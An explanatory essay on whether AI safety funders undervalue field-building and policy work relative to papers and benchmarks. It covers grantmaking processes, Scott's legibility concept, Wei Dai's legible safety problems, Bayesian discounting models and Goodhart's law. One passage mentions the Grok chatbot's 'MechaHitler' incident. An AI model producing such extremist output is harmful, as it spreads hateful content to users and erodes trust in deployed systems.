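# Bias toward legible outputs in the funding and evaluation of AI safety work

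## How AI safety work is funded and judged

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including catastrophes that would affect most of humanity. Alignment is the part that deals with the AI systems themselves, including how to train a model to do what its developers and users intend and how to check that it does. AI governance deals with the people who build and use the systems, and with the laws, standards, company policies and treaties that might bind them. Donors gave this young field about $9 million in 2017, according to *Grantmaking for AI safety*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The guide's best guess is that all philanthropic funding up to mid-2026 still totals less than $5 billion.

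Money and people in AI safety are spread across four main kinds of work. Technical researchers run experiments on models, build tests for dangerous abilities and study how the networks work internally. Policy researchers work out what governments and companies should do, and advocates try to get them to do it. Field-builders bring people and organisations into the field and equip them through courses, fellowships, workshops and career advice, which some funders call capacity-building. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Oehlsen instead divide the field into visibility (finding out what AI can do), safeguards and capacity, which puts benchmark-builders and journalists in the same group.

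Papers and benchmarks are legible outputs, meaning that an outsider can easily identify, attribute and judge them. It is much harder to see that a workshop helped a newcomer become a good researcher, or that a legislator trusts an adviser. Some people in the field complain that funders and evaluators undervalue whatever they cannot easily see. Whether the complaint is fair depends partly on who the funders and evaluators are and how they decide.

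### Who pays

The largest philanthropic funder of AI safety work by a wide margin is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. According to Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and is on track for more than $1 billion in 2026, with $352 million in August alone. 80,000 Hours, whose main funder is Coefficient Giving, reports a 2025 figure of over $400 million, which Coefficient Giving's staff gave it privately. The two totals presumably differ in what they include.

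Funding for technical research has grown faster than the rest. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger puts technical AI safety giving at $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025, across more than 200 grants. If the totals above include those sums, technical research rose from about 27% of the portfolio to about 45%. Berger says better models had made safety experiments more tractable, so progress was limited by funding and talent rather than ideas. His explanation doesn't involve legibility, though a critic could still cite the shift as evidence of a bias toward legible outputs.

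The other philanthropic funders are far smaller. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Its evaluators recommended $34.33 million of grants in 2025, according to the fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, and *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* puts the AI share at about $29 million. For 2026 the fund estimates $20 million to $40 million, some of it for climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement. Longview Philanthropy advises wealthy donors and runs its own funds. One of these raised $20 million between December 2024 and September 2025 and paid out $11.1 million to 18 organisations, according to Longview's *Frontier AI Fund*. Macroscopic Ventures makes grants and investments. In autumn 2026 it joined another funder in a funding call worth around $10 million, according to Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative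 AI*.

The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants to individuals and new projects. From 2017 on it made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to its parent organisation, EA Funds. In August 2026 its managers announced that they were closing it. Coefficient committed ten times the fund's lifetime total in one month, so the way Coefficient judges work is close to the way the whole philanthropic field judges it. Applicants whom Coefficient refuses can try elsewhere, but funders often back the same groups. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026), for instance, lists both Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the research organisation's principal supporters.

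AI companies and governments also pay for safety research. The companies employ their own safety researchers, and some support outside researchers. Thinking Machines Lab, for example, offers up to $50,000 in credits on its model-training service for safety work on models that anyone can download (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). Britain's government runs the AI Security Institute, which tests models, and a Coefficient grantee organises outside engineers to help build those tests, according to Open Philanthropy's review of 2024. None of these totals include political spending. By October 2026, committees backing pro-safety candidates had become a major source of funding in the American midterm elections, according to Hashim and Irwin's *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (2026).

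Much more money may be coming. 80,000 Hours cites Nan Ransohoff's estimate that Anthropic's staff and the OpenAI Foundation could give $37 billion to $100 billion a year, across all causes, once both companies are public. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) described this money as dependent on two stock-market listings. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic had listed by late November. Chen also suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz already hold much of their wealth in AI, in which case a crash in AI valuations would reduce the money available from both current and new donors.

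### From proposal to decision

In a hypothetical case, two former congressional staffers apply to Coefficient for $400,000 to train people who will advise legislators on AI. They might be responding to a request for proposals, a public notice of what a funder would like to support. According to 80,000 Hours, a single request can bring in 500 projects. One grantmaker investigates how much good the project would do if it went well and whether these two people can make it go well.

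Coefficient has published six criteria for AI governance grants. Grantmakers consider the theory of change (how applicants expect their activities to reduce the risk), the track record, the applicants' strategic judgment, their awareness of what could go wrong, the cost-effectiveness of the budget and the scale of the request. They weigh these "holistically", without assigning points. Critics who want written scoring rubrics dislike this.

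80,000 Hours explains that rough cost-effectiveness estimates are less common in AI safety than in some other areas of philanthropy, and that grantmakers mostly rely on rules of thumb, gut feeling, talks with colleagues and the results of similar grants. Because applicants have an incentive to present themselves favorably, the investigator also contacts people who have worked with them and neutral experts who can judge their output. This puts the staffers at some disadvantage to a pair of researchers, whose papers the investigator can simply forward to an expert. Still, grantmakers do judge qualities that no paper records. The guide's author has often heard the comment "I don't think this person would come across well on Capitol Hill."

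A grant investigator can propose funding only part of a request, or tie further money to certain milestones. If the investigator favours a grant, they send a written recommendation to someone more senior. A typical grant at Coefficient Giving now needs active sign-off from only one person besides the investigator. The process can be very quick. Twelve days after the first conversation, Coefficient approved $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist, to set up an institute.

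The need for sign-off can add to the bias toward legible projects. After weeks of phone calls, the investigator may understand the staffers' plan very well, but the person who approves the grant mainly has the write-up to go on. The problem is worse when a donor makes the final decision, because donors usually know less about the field than the grantmaker does. 80,000 Hours warns that a grantmaker who must persuade them needs "an especially clear and legible case". A project can therefore lose out at sign-off even though the investigator saw its worth. Coefficient's shorter chain of approval should reduce that pressure, but an adviser to outside donors has less room to reduce it.

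Grantmakers at Open Philanthropy wrote down predictions about the main outcomes of grants they approved, which let them check their judgment later. Staff at Longview Philanthropy hold regular check-ins after paying out a grant and ask, among other things, whether the grant made the world better and whether they would make it again.

At the Long-Term Future Fund, a principal investigator scored each application from -5 to +5, other fund managers could add their own scores, and the fund made the grant if the average cleared a threshold. The threshold was 2.0 until November 2022, 2.5 until July 2023, and 2.9 after that, rising as applications improved and donations fell. An application with an average of 2.3 would have been funded in October 2022 but rejected a year later with the same scores, so a rejection is weak evidence of what evaluators think of a kind of work.

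To show donors what their money would buy, the fund's managers also published invented but representative grants for different budgets. They made these by blending a few real applications drawn at random, so the list is only an illustration. A year's stipend for a theoretical computer scientist to look for new ways that models fail ($55,000) was included even at the smallest budget, while a project-management workshop for staff of like-minded organisations ($10,000) and communications coaching ($58,000) appeared only at the 2.0 level. That ordering fits the bias critics complain of, but the list placed lower still a trip to present an alignment paper at a prestigious conference, in a case where the managers did not think the research had much impact.

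In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's "S-Process", several evaluators each specify how much good every additional dollar would do for each application. Tallinn similarly specifies how much he wants to defer to each evaluator. Software turns these inputs into proposed grants, which he can adjust. A round takes six to eight months. Twelve evaluators took part in 2025. According to the fund, the six on the main track recommended $46,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest alignment groups, while the three on a track devoted to freedom recommended $1,561,000. Some of that gap may be a division of labour, since evaluators confer during the round, but evaluators who were all relying on the same publication count would not differ by a factor of thirty.

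### Waiting for proposals or going out to find them

All of that is passive grantmaking, in which someone applies and the funder evaluates. In active grantmaking, the funder's staff decide that a project ought to exist, then look for a founder or persuade an existing group to take it on. For example, while at Coefficient, Julian Hazell noticed that fellowships had a good track record and suggested that the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research organisation, start one on practical policy skills. The institute had already considered the idea, and according to 80,000 Hours, his advice and a grant persuaded it to go ahead. Here a funder pushed an organisation that produces papers towards field-building, which is the opposite of what the complaint would predict.

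Active grantmaking should be a good remedy for a bias towards visible work, because a project that does not exist yet has no outputs to count. But it is slow, and Coefficient Giving found that helping to create a new grantee takes far more labour per dollar at first than funding an existing one, though Berger thinks it can produce better results later.

AI safety grantmakers are in short supply. In March 2026 Hazell estimated that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigated and recommended AI safety grants. He had low confidence in the figure, which took him twenty minutes to produce, and a wider count that included programme leaders and advisers came to 70 to 90. If the people in the narrower count had to place the $1 billion that Coefficient alone expects to commit in 2026, each would handle roughly $17 million to $33 million that year. Grantmakers with that workload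 will probably rely on what they can check quickly, such as papers.

Donors who give on their own may be worse placed. According to EA Funds, those without a wide network mostly hear about organisations that are already visible, which tend to need an extra dollar least. EA Funds makes this claim in a pitch for giving through a fund instead, but the mechanism is plausible. Professional grantmakers have a related problem. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, an announcement from the Long-Term Future Fund, notes that grantmakers rarely have deep knowledge of any one area, which makes it hard to build conviction in promising ideas that are overlooked or "low status".

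The same announcement also contains a legal reason why unusual work can go unfunded. Grants to individuals, and to projects close to policy and advocacy, were often legally complex for the fund's host organisation, and the outgoing manager admits that this influenced what he was willing to consider. An outsider who saw only the list of grants could easily mistake legal caution for a low opinion of the work.

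### Hits-based giving, and the charge in four parts

Open Philanthropy and EA Funds have stated policies that count against the charge that they favour legible outputs. Open Philanthropy committed itself to "hits-based giving", which meant it would back projects without strong evidence that they would work, on the reasoning that a few very large successes can make up for many failures. EA Funds has adopted the same approach for the Transformative AI Fund, its successor to the Long-Term Future Fund, and expects most grants to achieve little or nothing.

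Coefficient Giving's favourite example is a field-building grant it made in 2019. It gave $250,000 to some Stanford students whose side project was a summer programme to prepare software engineers for careers in AI safety. The programme became ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, or MATS. According to Coefficient, the first cohort had five fellows, the programme now takes around 100 at a time, and its staff report that over 80% of alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. The grant was not based on a large body of published papers. Berger chose the example because it succeeded, and does not mention the unsuccessful grants from the same years.

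A funder's tolerance for failure counts against the charge that it is biased toward legible outputs, but it does not determine which long shots the funder notices. A grantmaker could accept a 90% chance of failure from a researcher with five good papers while asking a workshop organiser for proof of impact. The argument for the charge has four premises.

1. Evaluators (donors, grantmakers, reviewers, employers and peers) see papers and benchmarks better than they see field-building, policy work that runs on personal contact and trust, or the handing on of know-how that nobody can fully write down.
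2. They mark the less visible work down by more than the evidence warrants. A fair evaluator would also lower an estimate when the evidence is thin, so a low rating is not enough to establish this.
3. Money, talent and status follow those ratings.
4. The work that nobody did as a result was worth more at the margin, for the next dollar or the next person, than the work that went ahead. If it was worth less, the evaluators' bias did no damage to the portfolio.

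## What makes an output legible

The idea that evaluators "see" papers better than other work borrows a metaphor from the study of government. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the political scientist and anthropologist James C. Scott set out to explain why states have so often been hostile to people who move around, such as nomads and runaway slaves. He came to think that rulers wanted them to settle because settled people are easier to tax, conscript and police. Early modern officials, who knew very little about their subjects, introduced permanent surnames, standard weights and land registers, which made society "legible" from the capital.

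Scott's model case is forestry in Prussia and Saxony in the late 18th century, where officials cared about a forest mainly for its timber revenue. To estimate that revenue, Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants through a sample plot to put a coloured nail in every tree, with one colour for each of five tree sizes. He then counted the leftover nails to work out how many trees of each size the plot held. Mathematicians calculated how much wood a standard tree of each size contained, and foresters could then estimate a whole forest's yield from tables. The tables left out the fodder, fruit, bedding and medicinal bark that peasants took from the same trees.

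Officials, who had so far simplified only their picture of the forest, then changed the forest to match it. They cleared the underbrush and planted spruce or pine in straight rows, all of one age, which made the trees easy to count and cut. The first generation grew so well that foresters in much of the world copied the method. The damage took about a century to become obvious. Pure spruce stands lost 20 to 30 percent of their production over two or three generations, partly because clearing the forest floor had deprived the soil of nutrients.

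The analogous worry in AI safety is that a grantmaker starts counting papers because they are easy to count, and researchers then choose projects that will yield papers. The analogy has limits. Scott calls simplification an unremarkable tool of modern government, and credits hospital statistics with the discovery of Legionnaires' disease and AIDS. The worst disasters he describes also required an overconfident ideology, an authoritarian state and a society too weak to resist, whereas a funder can only refuse to pay. A reviewer of *Seeing Like a State* in the London Review of Books complained that Scott tells stories without noticing the biases that storytelling brings. The forest example is good evidence that this kind of harm can happen and stay hidden for a long time, but it doesn't show how often the harm occurs.

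### Three tests

Two blog posts, Ribbonfarm's *A Big Little Idea Called Legibility* (2010) and Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2017), introduced Scott's idea to new readers. The word is now common in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, but its meaning has loosened there. *The way EA uses "legible" is not very legible*, a complaint on the movement's forum, reports 814 search results for the word and suggests "clear", "understandable" or "verifiable" instead. One reader replied that none of these is an exact substitute. A goal can be clear even if people don't know how to measure success, and it can seem verifiable even if they can't grasp it at a glance.

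In *Illegible impact is still impact*, Worley classes lives saved, money donated and academic citations as legible impact, claims of research progress as "semi-legible", and helping a depressed friend who later finds a better job and donates more as illegible. Worley also defines legibility as the idea that *only* what is easy to explain and measure matters. This definition makes a mistaken belief part of the word's meaning, but papers can be legible without any bias if a funder reads them easily and still gives workshops their due.

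The narrower definition given earlier avoids this. Under that definition, an output is legible if an outsider can identify it, attribute it and judge its quality with little effort. Scott's account of land reform in Russia has close parallels to all three tests. Before the reform, a village household might farm ten to fifteen scattered strips, which the village reshuffled as families grew or shrank. The reformers wanted consolidated farms that officials could map, each with an identifiable owner and a value they could assess for tax.

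A typical machine-learning paper is highly legible. It has a title and a list of authors, and a specialist can form a fair opinion of it in an afternoon. When a young researcher has taken a course, had a good mentor and worked in two laboratories, it is much harder to tell how much each contributed to her skill, even for someone who is sure that she is skilled.

"Quality" here means how good the output is as the kind of thing it is, such as whether an experiment was sound or an argument valid, and not its effect on the world. Evaluators who prefer papers because they can "see the impact" may be seeing only the paper itself, since it can be just as hard to establish whether a paper made a catastrophe less likely as whether a workshop did.

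Several neighbouring words are easy to confuse with "legible":

- **Measurable.** A policy adviser can count her phone calls to legislators' staff exactly, but an outsider who reads the total learns nothing about whether her advice was any good.
- **Rigorous.** A correct 200-page proof that only four people can follow is as rigorous as anything gets, and most evaluators can't judge it cheaply. A version that a computer can check would settle whether it is correct, though not whether it matters.
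- **Public.** A research group could post ten years of raw meeting notes online. Anyone could read them and almost nobody could work out who had contributed what.
- **Credible.** If a grantmaker trusts a senior researcher who vouches for a student, the praise is credible even though the grantmaker has no work to inspect. A paper with an obvious error in its main table is the opposite case, since the reader can judge it very quickly and has no reason to believe it.

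### Legible to whom

Bruges in 1500 was a tangle of lanes. A newly arrived trader would probably have got lost, but Scott points out that the city was perfectly legible to people who had grown up there. Land maps, by contrast, served officials from outside the village. Villagers had little use for them, because everybody already knew who held the meadow by the river and what its hay was worth.

An output is legible or illegible only to a particular observer. Suppose an adviser has answered a senator's questions about AI for two years. The senator's staff know which of the adviser's warnings proved right and which amendment she drafted, but a grantmaker in California sees only a list of meetings. If the output is instead a paper on the internal workings of neural networks, the grantmaker knows three people who can assess it by tomorrow, while the staff may not know any. Worley notices something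 similar in animal welfare, where people in the field share enough assumptions to understand one another's results, while outsiders find the same work silly or incoherent.

The grantmaker can make the adviser's work more legible by phoning the senator's office, but this takes a few hours and the staff may not be frank. "At low cost" is therefore a matter of degree and depends on whom the evaluator knows. For the charge against funders, the relevant observer is an evaluator who took no part in the work and has many other applications to read.

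### Wei Dai's illegible problems

AI safety researchers also call problems legible, in a different sense. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (November 2025), Wei Dai calls a safety problem legible if company leaders and policymakers understand it well enough that they are unlikely to allow an AI system to be deployed until the problem is solved. One example is models that help terrorists build bioweapons. An illegible problem is obscure, hard to understand or in a common blind spot, so leaders may well deploy a system without solving it. Dai's later post *Problems I've tried to legibilize* lists candidates, including the foundations of ethics, decision theory, and the danger that power granted by AI will corrupt the people who receive it.

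Dai argues that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing catastrophe. Suppose a company understands problem A, doesn't understand problem B, and will release a very powerful system as soon as researchers solve A. If they solve A in 2028 instead of 2032, the company releases the system with B unsolved, and other people lose four years in which they could have solved B or explained it to the company. On this view, work on A does harm by bringing the release forward, as does work that makes AI more powerful. Explaining B to the company is almost as good as solving it, because the company would then wait for B too.

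Dai himself raised the objection, which traces back to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, that people may have to solve a legible problem to learn how to solve a less legible one. For example, training current models on human ratings of their answers might build the skills needed to align much more capable systems later. Dai responds by asking whether there are still less legible problems that would be safer and more valuable to work on.

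One commenter pointed out that legibility usually comes gradually. If leaders half understand a problem, trying to solve it may be a good way to help them understand the rest. In that case, there is no sharp choice between solving the problem and explaining it.

Others attacked what one of them named "the halt assumption", that leaders will wait. As evidence, this commenter recalled that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with xAI about a week after the company's chatbot, Grok, had its "MechaHitler" incident. That is weak evidence about catastrophic risks, because a customer may tolerate an embarrassing failure in a system that isn't very dangerous. Still, if leaders don't wait, they will deploy on the same date whether or not A is solved, and the system will be worse if it isn't. Dai replied that the argument still works for any problem that really would delay deployment. That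 is true, but it may narrow the argument a great deal, because if few known problems would delay a release, the criticism doesn't apply to most work on legible problems.

A more specific objection concerned the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whose move to Anthropic had prompted Dai's post. The commenter thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to delay a model because the document describing how it should behave was mediocre, so without Carlsmith the document would be worse and dangerous AI would arrive just as soon. The commenter also argued that the best time to work on a danger may be when it is most legible, because researchers can then demonstrate it in experiments and test fixes. Dai had compared problems that are equally easy to make progress on, but in practice the legible ones are often easier.

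Given these objections, Dai's argument is sound only in a fairly narrow case, where leaders understand a problem, will wait until it is solved, and won't learn much about the other problems from the work. It isn't a good reason to dismiss legible safety problems in general.

Dai's complaint also differs from the one about legible outputs. Dai worries that leaders may not understand a danger and may deploy too early. The complaint about legible outputs is that funders may pass over good work because evaluators can see too little of it. An illegible problem can still produce a legible output, such as a well-argued paper on the foundations of ethics. The reverse is true of private coaching for engineers who stop chatbots from helping with bioweapons, where the problem is legible but the output is not. Dai's own remedy often takes the form of essays, which outsiders can find, attribute and read.

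Dai suspects that funders, too, overlook problems that leaders find obscure. If so, an organisation could publish constantly and still struggle to raise money because its subject is obscure. One commenter suspected that many neglected problems are neglected for good reason, and asked for examples of once-obscure alignment problems that now look obviously important.

### Hard cases

A category such as "theoretical research" can contain both legible and illegible outputs. Theorems are usually easy to attribute and reasonably easy for specialists to check. But if a researcher proves an important theorem and tells nobody, for fear that it would help people build more dangerous systems, the theorem is illegible because outsiders can't identify it. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has had a policy of keeping some of its research private for this kind of reason. If the researcher shows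 the theorem to one grantmaker in confidence, it may become legible to that grantmaker only.

A workshop with good attendance figures is mostly not legible, even though it appears to be. Any outsider can find out that it took place, who organised it and that 40 people came, but attendance is only a proxy for the organisers' goal of producing better researchers. Funding workshops by headcount also gives organisers a reason to fill seats.

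The widely cited but useless benchmark is a harder case. Outsiders can identify it and know who built it. If it is badly made and a specialist could discover this in an hour, it is legible, and a competent evaluator will mark it down. If it is a well-made test of something that has no bearing on safety, it is still legible under the definition, because an outsider can easily judge how good a test it is. Its citations are evidence that other researchers found it convenient or needed something to compare their models on, but they are poor evidence that anyone is safer. Some legible work is worthless, and funders who overrate it are making a mistake even if they treat workshops fairly.

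When an adviser sends a legislator's office an unpublished memo and a clause from it ends up in a law, the public can read the law but can't trace the clause to the memo. The staffer who received the memo can easily make that connection and judge how good the memo was, so the output is legible only in that office. If the memo leaks, everyone can see that its wording matches the statute, but they still won't know whether the legislature would have passed the same clause without it.

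## When a lower estimate is a bias and when it is sound

Suppose a grantmaker rates a workshop below a paper that looked equally promising on first reading. A critic may say she has marked the workshop down by more than the evidence warrants. She may reply that she knows less about the workshop and has allowed for that. Working out how large a fair allowance would be helps to decide between them.

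### Two thousand proposals

Suppose an evaluator receives proposals for 1,000 research projects and 1,000 workshops, all costing the same. The true values of the proposals in each class follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a mean of 10 and a variance of 16, in arbitrary units, so the two classes are equally good. The evaluator wants to fund every proposal worth more than 15, because the money could do that much good elsewhere. About 106 proposals in each class have a true value above 15.

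The evaluator can't see true values. She sees a reading, which is the true value plus random error. For research projects she can send earlier papers to a specialist, and the error has a variance of only 4. For workshops she has attendance figures and one or two references, and the error has a variance of 48. Bayes' rule, the standard way to combine new evidence with what one already believes, gives her best estimate as a weighted average:

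estimate = w × reading + (1 − w) × class mean

w = variance of true values ÷ (variance of true values + variance of error)

For research, w is 16/20, or 0.8, and for workshops it is 16/64, or 0.25. *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets* (Aigner and Cain, 1977) used the same formula to study how employers judge workers from test scores. Testing experts call w the reliability of the test.

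If a research project and a workshop both have a reading of 20, the evaluator's estimates are 18 for the research and 12.5 for the workshop, so she funds only the research. To reach an estimate of 15, a research project needs a reading of 16.25 and a workshop needs 30. Very few workshops have readings that high, so she funds about 81 research projects and 6 workshops.

Nobody could do better than she did with the same evidence, so unequal funding doesn't prove bias, even if a critic can show that the two classes are equally good on average. There is still a loss, because at least 100 good workshops go unfunded and neither she nor the critic can identify them.

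Suppose an evaluator wrongly believes that workshops have a mean value of 8. She therefore requires a reading of 36 to fund one, and funds fewer than one workshop in a thousand. This is legibility bias in the strict sense, because her estimates are lower than the evidence supports. But an outsider who sees 81 research grants and no workshops would have trouble distinguishing her from a fair evaluator who funded no workshops that year by chance.

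| Class and evaluator | Error variance | Weight on reading | Reading needed | Funded per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research, fair evaluator | 4 | 0.80 | 16.25 | 81 |
| Workshops, fair evaluator | 48 | 0.25 | 30 | 6 |
| Workshops, evaluator who assumes a mean of 8 | 48 | 0.25 | 36 | 0.6 |
| Workshops, fair evaluator with better evidence | 12 | 0.57 | 18.75 | 49 |

The last row shows the effect of halving the standard deviation of the error, which cuts the variance from 48 to 12. The fair evaluator now funds about 49 workshops instead of 6. She could get evidence this good by consulting four independent references where she used to consult one. (Four friends who have all heard the same story don't count as four.)

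She should be willing to pay up to about $1.5 million for that, or $1,500 per workshop proposal, if each grant is $400,000, like the one the former congressional staffers wanted. After subtracting what the money could do elsewhere, the 49 workshops are worth about 58 units more than the 6 were, roughly as much as four projects at the bar. A budget of $1,500 per proposal would cover some phone calls but not a careful study of every workshop, so she can use the money better by looking closely only at the promising ones.

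The discount also depends on how selective the funder is. Weak evidence pulls every estimate towards the class mean, which helps poor projects as much as it hurts good ones. If funders had enough money to lower the bar to 5, the same fair evaluator would fund about 919 research projects and 994 workshops, although only 894 in each class deserved it. So noisy evidence puts workshops at a disadvantage only when funders are looking for unusually good projects, as they do in hits-based giving.

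### Where the starting point comes from

The evaluator in the example knows the mean and spread of each class, but real funders have to guess them. Much of the disagreement about fair discounts is about these guesses, which statisticians call the prior.

Some donors thought the charity evaluator GiveWell focused too much on what could be measured, while other critics thought it should rely more on explicit calculations. GiveWell answered the second group in *Why we can't take expected value estimates literally (even when they're unbiased)* (2011). One example is a choice between a new restaurant with three reviews averaging 5 stars and an older one with 200 reviews averaging 4.75. Most people sensibly trust the older one more. Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for GiveWell and got the same weighted average as above.

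The post admits the prior is hard to justify. A beer-rating site can treat each beer as though it had ten extra reviews at the site's average score, but even there, nobody has explained why the number should be ten rather than one or a hundred. For a charity, it also isn't clear which average to use. An estimate for a deworming programme could start from the average deworming charity, the average health charity or the average charity of any kind, and nobody knows any of those figures.

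A reader, David Barry, showed in the comments how much the choice matters. He took a published estimate of roughly $100 per life saved for one kind of health programme and assumed it came from the top 5% of the range. The expected cost for an unexamined charity is then about $4,500 per life if the middle 95% of such charities differ in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10,000, but about $260 if they differ by a factor of only 10. Two careful people could therefore look at the same estimate and disagree by a factor of 17.

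The philosopher Toby Ord, then at Giving What We Can, accepted that rough estimates need adjusting but objected to the assumed distribution. He thought that a few health programmes were far better than a normal or log-normal distribution would allow. If that is true of AI safety too, then a very high estimate is less likely to be an error and should be adjusted down less than in the example. Hits-based funders believe something like this about their grants, and they should apply it to workshops and trusted advisers as well as to researchers.

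A false prior may also last a long time in philanthropy. Aigner and Cain doubted that employers would keep underrating a group of workers by mistake unless they all made the same error, because competitors who judged better would take their business. But a foundation doesn't go bankrupt by underrating workshops. In AI safety, one foundation supplies most of the money, so an error it makes is close to an error everybody makes. And if it funds almost no workshops, it gets very little evidence that could change its mind.

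### What rewards do to the work

So far the projects have stayed the same whatever the evaluator does, but in reality people find out what funders reward and adjust. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, modelled this with a worker who divides limited attention between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. One example is a proposal to pay teachers according to test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drill basic skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, which the tests didn't measure.

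To illustrate the opponents' worry, suppose a researcher has 10 units of effort and spends *a* of them on papers and *b* on training newcomers. The value of her work to the field is 2√(ab).

- At an even split of 5 and 5, the value is 2√25 = 10.
- At 8 and 2, it is 2√16 = 8.
- At 10 and 0, it is 0.

If a funder starts rewarding papers and she moves from the first split to the second, her effort on papers rises by 60% while the value of her work falls by 20%, and a funder who counted only papers would see the change as an improvement.

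How much harm the reward does depends heavily on the formula. With 2√(ab), each task is worthless without the other. If the value were *a* + *b*, all three splits would be worth 10 and the reward would do no harm. AI safety presumably falls somewhere in between, and the answer may differ between the individual and the field. One researcher can safely give up training if plenty of other people are doing it, but the field is in trouble if they all give it up.

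Holmstrom and Milgrom considered a homeowner who hires a contractor and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and helpful. They proved that in the extreme case where the job is worth nothing without care, the best contract pays a fixed wage with no bonus for speed. Any bonus, however small, makes him put all his effort into speed, because both kinds of effort are equally tiring and only speed earns him more. On a fixed wage he has no reason to prefer one task and will divide his time as the homeowner asks. The proof assumes that people don't mind working up to a point, so they will do a reasonable amount without a bonus. This seems true of many people who choose AI safety as a career.

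In less extreme cases, some reward for the measured task may be right. But suppose another hour on papers is worth 3, an hour of training is worth 5, and each extra hour on papers displaces 0.8 hours of training. The extra hour then adds 3 but loses 4 in training, so the funder shouldn't encourage it. If the two activities help each other, as when a researcher trains a student by writing a paper with him, rewarding papers also encourages training, and the funder should reward them.

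Employers can also divide the jobs differently. In the model, the best arrangement is to give one worker the easily measured tasks, with stronger rewards for results, and give a colleague the rest. A funder could likewise pay some people for research output and give others a steady salary for running courses. This won't work if newcomers can learn only from somebody who is doing research.

A fair discount can therefore do damage that the Bayesian example leaves out. The evaluator may be right about every proposal and still, over several years, lead people to stop proposing workshops. Field evidence from science funding and development aid can help show how far people actually shift their effort towards measured tasks.

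### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

Goodhart's law covers a wider class of failures. It is named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy in the 1970s. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes him as saying that a pattern observed in statistics tends to "collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The popular version is that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

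Steele (1999) explains in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that a regularity may be real but depend on the institutions of the time. Suppose that in the early days of AI safety, when nobody gained much by publishing, the people with the most papers also had the most insight. A funder notices and starts giving money to those with the most papers. Researchers then split one result into three papers, or pick topics that reviewers like, and the connection between papers and insight weakens.

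Optimizing a measure doesn't always completely break its link to the real goal. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which optimizing the measure further stops helping the goal, from a strong form, in which it harms the goal. The paper proves that the outcome depends on the gap between the measure and the goal, especially on how often that gap is enormous. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also defines a case with no Goodhart effect, in which the measure stays informative however hard one optimizes it and the goal rises to its maximum.

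The two thousand proposals fall under that harmless case. Their errors are normal and independent of true value, so a higher reading always means a higher expected value, even for workshops. If a few projects had very large errors instead, the highest readings might come mainly from them. Citation counts probably carry some of this risk, since a paper can be cited merely because it is convenient.

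Campbell's law, from the American social scientist Donald Campbell, is that the more heavily people rely on a number to make decisions, the more others will be tempted to falsify it, and the more it will distort the activity it was meant to track. Holmstrom and Milgrom give the example of a geography teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 after giving her students the answers to a state test to improve her performance rating.

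These laws apply to informal measures too. A funder who ignores papers and relies on senior people's opinions is still using a proxy, and applicants can then spend their time pleasing those people.

### The case for a large discount

The Bayesian example assumes that all 2,000 applicants are honest and would have applied anyway. Without those assumptions, the case for discounting illegible work becomes much stronger.

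If a funder gains a reputation for accepting claims it can't check, it will attract people who couldn't get money from a stricter funder. Economists call this adverse selection. Suppose workshops become known as an easy way to get a grant, and the mean value of workshop proposals falls from 10 to 8. An evaluator who had always assumed a mean of 8 was biased before the fall but is now correct. Critics who say a funder's prior is too low need to know something about the applicant pool, including the people who would apply if the funder relaxed its standards.

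Dishonesty is worse. When very few honest projects in a class can clear the bar, a very small number of dishonest ones is enough to make funding the class worse than funding none of it. The fair evaluator's 6 funded workshops are worth about 15.6 each on average, just above the bar. If she also funds one worthless workshop whose organiser knows how to make it look outstanding, the average falls to about 13.4, and she would have done better to fund no workshops. The same fraud among the 81 research projects, if the specialist missed it, would lower their average only from 16.6 to 16.4.

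GiveWell argues that if donors went by a programme's claimed value and ignored the quality of the evidence, charities would do best to announce an ambitious programme and keep quiet about their actual operations. A discount for weak evidence gives charities a reason to be open. It also gives workshop organisers a reason to follow up with their participants, which would help honest organisers most.

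A stranger can send a funder a good paper, but if she says that a congressman trusts her, the funder can't check the claim, so she needs somebody to vouch for her. People with friends at the funder will find that easier to arrange, so funders who want to be more generous to illegible work could easily end up being more generous to people they already know.

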